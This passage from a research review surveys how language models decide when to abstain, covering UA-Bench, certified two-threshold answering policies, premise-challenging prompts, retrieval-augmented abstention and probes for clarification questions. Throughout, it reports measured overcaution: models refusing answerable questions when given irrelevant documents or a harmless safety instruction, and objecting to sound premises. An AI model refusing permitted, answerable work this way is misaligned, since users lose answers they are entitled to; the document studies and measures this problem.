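When a reason for abstaining is rare, the operator has to label many questions to measure recall on it. If only 5% of users' questions have false premises, finding 50 of them means labeling about 1,000. Even with those 50, if the measured recall is 0.40, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.26 and 0.54.

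Some commercial models provide no usable score, so the operator can't calculate an AUROC. The operator can run a rougher test by trying several prompts with different levels of caution. If one of them restores both the old recall for each reason to abstain and the old rate of over-refusal, the original prompt was probably only too cautious or not cautious enough for the new domain. If every gain in recall loses far more good answers than it did before, the model is probably worse in the new domain at distinguishing questions it should answer from those it shouldn't.

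## Systems that treat the reasons separately

Treating the reasons separately could help a system decide when to abstain or choose a useful reply when it does, but it isn't always necessary. Arora and colleagues' GracefulRL model gave far fewer wrong answers even though they never labelled why a problem was too hard. One fallback was enough because every failure called for the same action. The distinction matters more if one user needs a correction and another needs a search, or if a single score fails to flag some of the questions the system should abstain on.

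### Naming the reason

Ren and colleagues built UA-Bench to test whether models can identify why they shouldn't answer. It has over 3,500 questions from six datasets. The model reasons about each question and then answers it, labels it deficient, or labels it sound but beyond the model's ability.

The deficient questions come from SelfAware and from maths problems with missing conditions. The sound ones include olympiad maths problems, multi-step questions from MuSiQue without their paragraphs, and tasks from GAIA, which usually require a web search. The models had no tools. A sound question counts as beyond a model only if that model fails it.

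Each label has its own F1 score. Let d be the share of deficient questions that the model labels deficient, and e the share of its failed sound questions that it wrongly labels the same way. Precision is then d/(d + e) and recall is d, which gives

F1 for deficient questions = 2d/(1 + d + e).

Similarly, let m be the share of failed sound questions on which the model admits its own limits, and n the share of deficient questions on which it does so wrongly:

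F1 for own limits = 2m/(1 + m + n).

Using shares instead of counts stops the larger group from dominating. But a model that called every question deficient would still score 66.7% on the first measure, because d and e would both be 1. The table includes this score for comparison.

| Model | Factual, deficient | Factual, own limits | Maths, deficient | Maths, own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything deficient | 66.7 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
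| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |

Qwen3-8B's score of 69.8 on deficient factual questions is therefore much less impressive than it looks. Its score for recognizing its own limits was 4.0, which means it acknowledged those limits on only 2% to 3% of the sound factual questions it failed to answer correctly.

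Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 for admitting its limits in maths, but its reasoning version scored 0.0. Both versions solved about 80% of the sound problems, so they had a similar number of failures they could have admitted. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning makes a model expect to find a solution, so it calls the question flawed when it finds none. The maths score was lower in the reasoning version for all five Qwen3 models that have one, but the score on factual questions was higher for three of them. GPT-5 mini is also a reasoning model and scored 89.5 in maths, so not all reasoning models have this problem.

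The models confused the two labels in both directions. One maths problem compares how fast two people make chocolates but never gives either person's output. Models often introduced symbols for the missing amounts and then attributed the failure to their own inability to find them. Another question was which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that lacked it often labelled the question vague. A system that relied on that label would ask the user to clarify a question that was already clear.

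The two models that Ren and colleagues examined on GAIA abstained about as often when asked for a reason, counting both labels together, as when they gave a plain "I don't know" reply. Accurate labels could therefore help a system choose its reply without making it more cautious.

Ren and colleagues then trained two models on 5,000 mathematics problems to choose the labels. Some problems were ordinary, some were rewritten to be extremely difficult, and some were missing a condition. A model earned 1 for a correct answer or label, 0 for admitting a limit on a problem it couldn't solve, and −1 for anything else. If a model has a chance p of solving an ordinary problem, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer only when p is above one half.

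| Own-limits score | Factual, before | Factual, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 35.6 | 54.1 | 18.7 | 60.8 |

Accuracy on sound questions rose slightly in both models. Training Qwen3-4B only on answerable problems lowered its maths score on deficient questions from 68.6 to 21.4.

The models improved on factual questions even though their training contained none, which is encouraging. But they may have learned to apply the own-limits label to any question that looks hard, which would also work on GAIA. SelfAware's distinctive wording could help with the factual questions. UA-Bench has no separate label for a false premise and leaves out questions with both kinds of problem.

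Another approach is to choose the reason before the model writes the refusal. In *PassiveQA* (2026), fixed rules check whether the query is too vague, whether the knowledge base covers the topic but not the specific question, or whether the required information is missing. The language model then explains the reason the rules chose, which prevents it from inventing one, although the rules can still choose the wrong reason.

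### Stated reasons in image models

The reason a model gives for refusing may not be what made it refuse. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Another language model classified each response as an attempted answer or as a refusal that cited the evidence, cited safety or gave no clear reason.

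One instruction told the models to refuse harmful requests and answer everything else normally. Although all the questions were harmless, placing this instruction before the question raised InternVL3-2B's refusals from 125 to 244. The model cited safety in only 12 of the 244 and the evidence in 144, up from 77. The instruction had apparently made it more willing to refuse in general, often for a reason that fitted the question. The instruction affected the other two models much less.

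Moving an instruction from before the question to after it also changed the type of response on 21% to 32% of the questions, depending on the model and instruction.

Training had a larger effect. Two of the four methods that Suresh and colleagues tested raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%, even without an instruction to refuse. But in up to a third of their responses, models trained this way both refused and attempted an answer. None of the trained models refused to describe an image, but describing an image is much easier than judging whether it supports a particular answer.

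The "evidence" label also covers false premises and ambiguous references. It can separate refusals made on these grounds from safety refusals, but it can't show whether a model detected a false premise or only a missing detail.

### A limit for each kind of error

Wagner used the finding that confidence and answerability separate different groups of questions to design a policy with two thresholds. The system answers only if

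answerability score ≥ τ_A and confidence score ≥ τ_C.

An operator can set separate limits on how many unanswerable questions the system answers and how many sound questions it answers wrongly. Wagner set the limits at 15% of unanswerable questions and 50% of the sound questions that the model would get wrong.

Wagner trained the scores and chose the thresholds on one part of SelfAware, then counted both kinds of error on a second part. A policy received a certificate only if the upper bounds on both error rates were within the limits. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. If a policy answers none of n unanswerable questions, the bound is

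1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 7% for 41 questions. Even a policy with no observed errors therefore needs enough test questions to meet a strict limit.

The table gives the share of right answers that each policy kept on a third part of the data. A tick marks a certified policy.

| Policy | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 12% ✓ | 38% | 27% ✓ | 31% ✓ | 41% |
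| Answerability only | 50% | 12% | 55% ✓ | 44% ✓ | 35% ✓ |
| Learned combination | 88% ✓ | 75% | 73% | 81% ✓ | 47% |
| Two thresholds | 62% | 75% | 100% | 75% ✓ | 47% ✓ |

The test contained only 16 right answers for Llama 3.1 8B. Two thresholds kept 12 of them (75%), while confidence alone kept 5 (31%). Wagner also repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the Llama data. The policy received a certificate in 68 of them and kept an average of 59% of the right answers.

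The learned combination merges both scores into one and uses a single threshold. It kept 13 of Llama's 16 right answers (81%), one more than the two-threshold policy. Most of the gain over confidence alone therefore seems to come from adding the answerability score, whether or not it has its own threshold.

In the Llama test, the learned combination had exactly the same bounds as the two-threshold policy, 7% for unanswerable questions and 38% for wrong answers, although Wagner argues that only separate thresholds can support separate guarantees for the two errors. The clearer advantage of separate thresholds is that an operator can be stricter about faulty questions without changing the confidence required for sound ones. The threshold that a question fails also suggests whether to examine the question or look for a missing fact, though keeping both scores alongside the combined one could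 provide the same hint.

These guarantees are loose, since a 50% limit lets through up to half of the wrong answers. Wagner also tried stricter limits of 20% and 30%, but could not certify the two-threshold policy for any model at either. On CREPE, where the wording reveals much less than on SelfAware, Wagner used an answerability threshold alone to cap answers to false-premise questions at 15%. Four of the five models met this limit, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions.

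### Deciding when to challenge a premise

Instead of simply abstaining, a system that suspects a false premise can tell the model to check the question. Wagner tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. Wagner then added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

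The model now challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The instruction made the model much more likely to object without making it much better at telling false premises from sound questions.

Wagner next used a probe to decide which questions should get the instruction. The probe was not trained on these questions, and Wagner set its threshold to select 35% of them.

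| Who gets the instruction | Llama, false premises challenged | Llama, sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5 7B, false premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B, sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With the probe, Llama made three correct challenges for every unjustified one. Giving the instruction to randomly selected questions did barely better than giving it to every question, so the gain came from the probe's choices and not just from fewer challenges.

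That ratio depends on having equal numbers of false-premise and sound questions, but only about a quarter of CREPE's questions have false premises. If the same rates held with that mix, half of Llama's challenges would be unjustified, compared with about 70% if every question got the instruction. The system would also miss 58% of the false premises.

A challenge helps only if it identifies the right mistake. Wagner automatically compared the models' replies with CREPE's reference corrections. When every question got the instruction, this check confirmed about 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. Some of the rest were confident but wrong, while others may have been valid corrections worded differently from the reference.

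### Combining memory with documents

A retrieval-augmented system can lack support for an answer in its documents, in the model's memory or in both. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested these combinations in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They first established which questions a model could answer from memory, then gave it documents that either contained the answer or were only superficially similar to the question.

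Qwen2.5 7B refused none of the questions it could answer from memory when it was given no documents, but it refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant documents. The model still had the knowledge to answer these questions, but it abstained because the documents did not contain the answers.

Zhou and colleagues also tried several training methods. R-Tuning teaches a model to refuse questions it got wrong. A second method does this with irrelevant documents in the prompt, so that the model learns to fall back on memory. A third includes both helpful and irrelevant documents but always trains the model to answer.

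| Training | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant documents | Right answers and proper refusals, ten irrelevant documents | All refusals, one helpful document among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 7.0% |
| Irrelevant documents, may refuse | 27.0% | 62.0% | 23.0% |
| Both kinds, always answer | 0.0% | 43.0% | 0.0% |

R-Tuning made the model refuse about two thirds of the questions it could answer from memory. Training with irrelevant documents gave the best overall result when every document was irrelevant, but the model trained this way still refused 23% of questions when one document contained the answer. It had learned to refuse questions it didn't know the answer to, and sometimes overlooked the document that contained the answer.

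Zhou and colleagues also designed a rule that considers both sources. It measures the model's uncertainty without documents, U_memory, and with them, U_documents, and calculates

ΔU = U_documents − U_memory.

The rule uses U_memory to judge whether the model can answer from memory, and ΔU to judge how the documents changed its uncertainty. It applies a refusal threshold only if neither memory nor the documents appear to support an answer. In a test where every document was irrelevant, over-refusal in the original model fell from 77.0% with a single uncertainty threshold to 28.2% with this rule. In the model trained to refuse with irrelevant documents, the rule lowered over-refusal from 46.2% to 17.6% and raised overall accuracy from 67.3% to 72.9%. Because the test included no useful documents, falling back on memory could never discard one. The method also has to run the model both with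 and without documents.

In *Divide-Then-Align*, the clearest test of using both sources, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 7B model to say "I don't know" only if neither its memory nor the documents contained the answer. They then repeated the training with labels based on just one source.

| Source of the labels | Right answers and proper abstentions | Questions with support in either source answered correctly | F1 for abstention |
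|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and documents | 64.1% | 63.7% | 63.3 |
| Documents only | 58.9% | 49.4% | 64.1 |
| Memory only | 45.8% | 32.6% | 58.0 |

Using both sources hardly changed the abstention score compared with using documents alone, but the model answered many more questions correctly. Labels based only on documents had taught it to decline questions it could answer from memory. Joren and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff when they fine-tuned Mistral 3 with information about whether the documents were sufficient. The model sometimes abstained more often but gave fewer correct answers.

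Sun and colleagues use the distinction only to decide whether to answer. Their model's standard refusal is that the question is beyond both its knowledge and the references. That reply wouldn't suit an operator who allows answers only from the documents.

### Asking for missing details in conversation

In a conversation, the user can often supply missing details, so a system could use a probe to decide when to ask for them. Kamiński and colleagues tested this with 423 conversations in which a simulated user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. The tasks were school maths problems, small programs and sentences written from data. When the probe indicated that a detail was missing, the model asked a question, and the simulated user answered with one of the remaining details.

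The probe was compared with plain generation, random timing and the true labels for whether the user had revealed enough information. It was also compared with repeating all the user's messages before the final answer. The table shows how often the models completed the task.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
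| Repeat the user's messages | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Ask when the probe indicates | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Ask according to the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Ask at random times | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |

The probe beat plain generation in two models, did worse in Qwen and made no clear difference in Ministral. Repeating the messages scored higher in all four models, with a clear advantage in Qwen and Granite.

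Poor detection explains little of this. Between 74% and 88% of the probe's questions came when a detail was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of randomly timed questions. Using the true labels instead of the probe raised success by at most 8 percentage points. Missed gaps did little harm because the models usually revised an early answer once the user gave the remaining details.

The timing of questions still mattered, since questions asked at random times did far worse than the probe's. Persistence may matter too, since a version that kept asking until the user had revealed every detail succeeded more often than the probe in all four models, and more often than repeating the messages in Gemma and Ministral. A real system couldn't follow this strategy exactly, because it wouldn't know how many details the user still had to give.

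Kamiński and colleagues also used probes to decide whether to abstain on single questions. This raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 percentage points over plain generation, but a one-line instruction to abstain did 5 to 9 points better than the probes. For the two models they examined more closely, the probes made the system abstain on 94% to 99% of mathematics problems and on none of the SQuAD questions. The probes usually ranked questions within each dataset better than chance, but a threshold learned from other datasets didn't suit the new ones. Because simple prompts did as well or better overall, they advise against relying on these probes as a safeguard.
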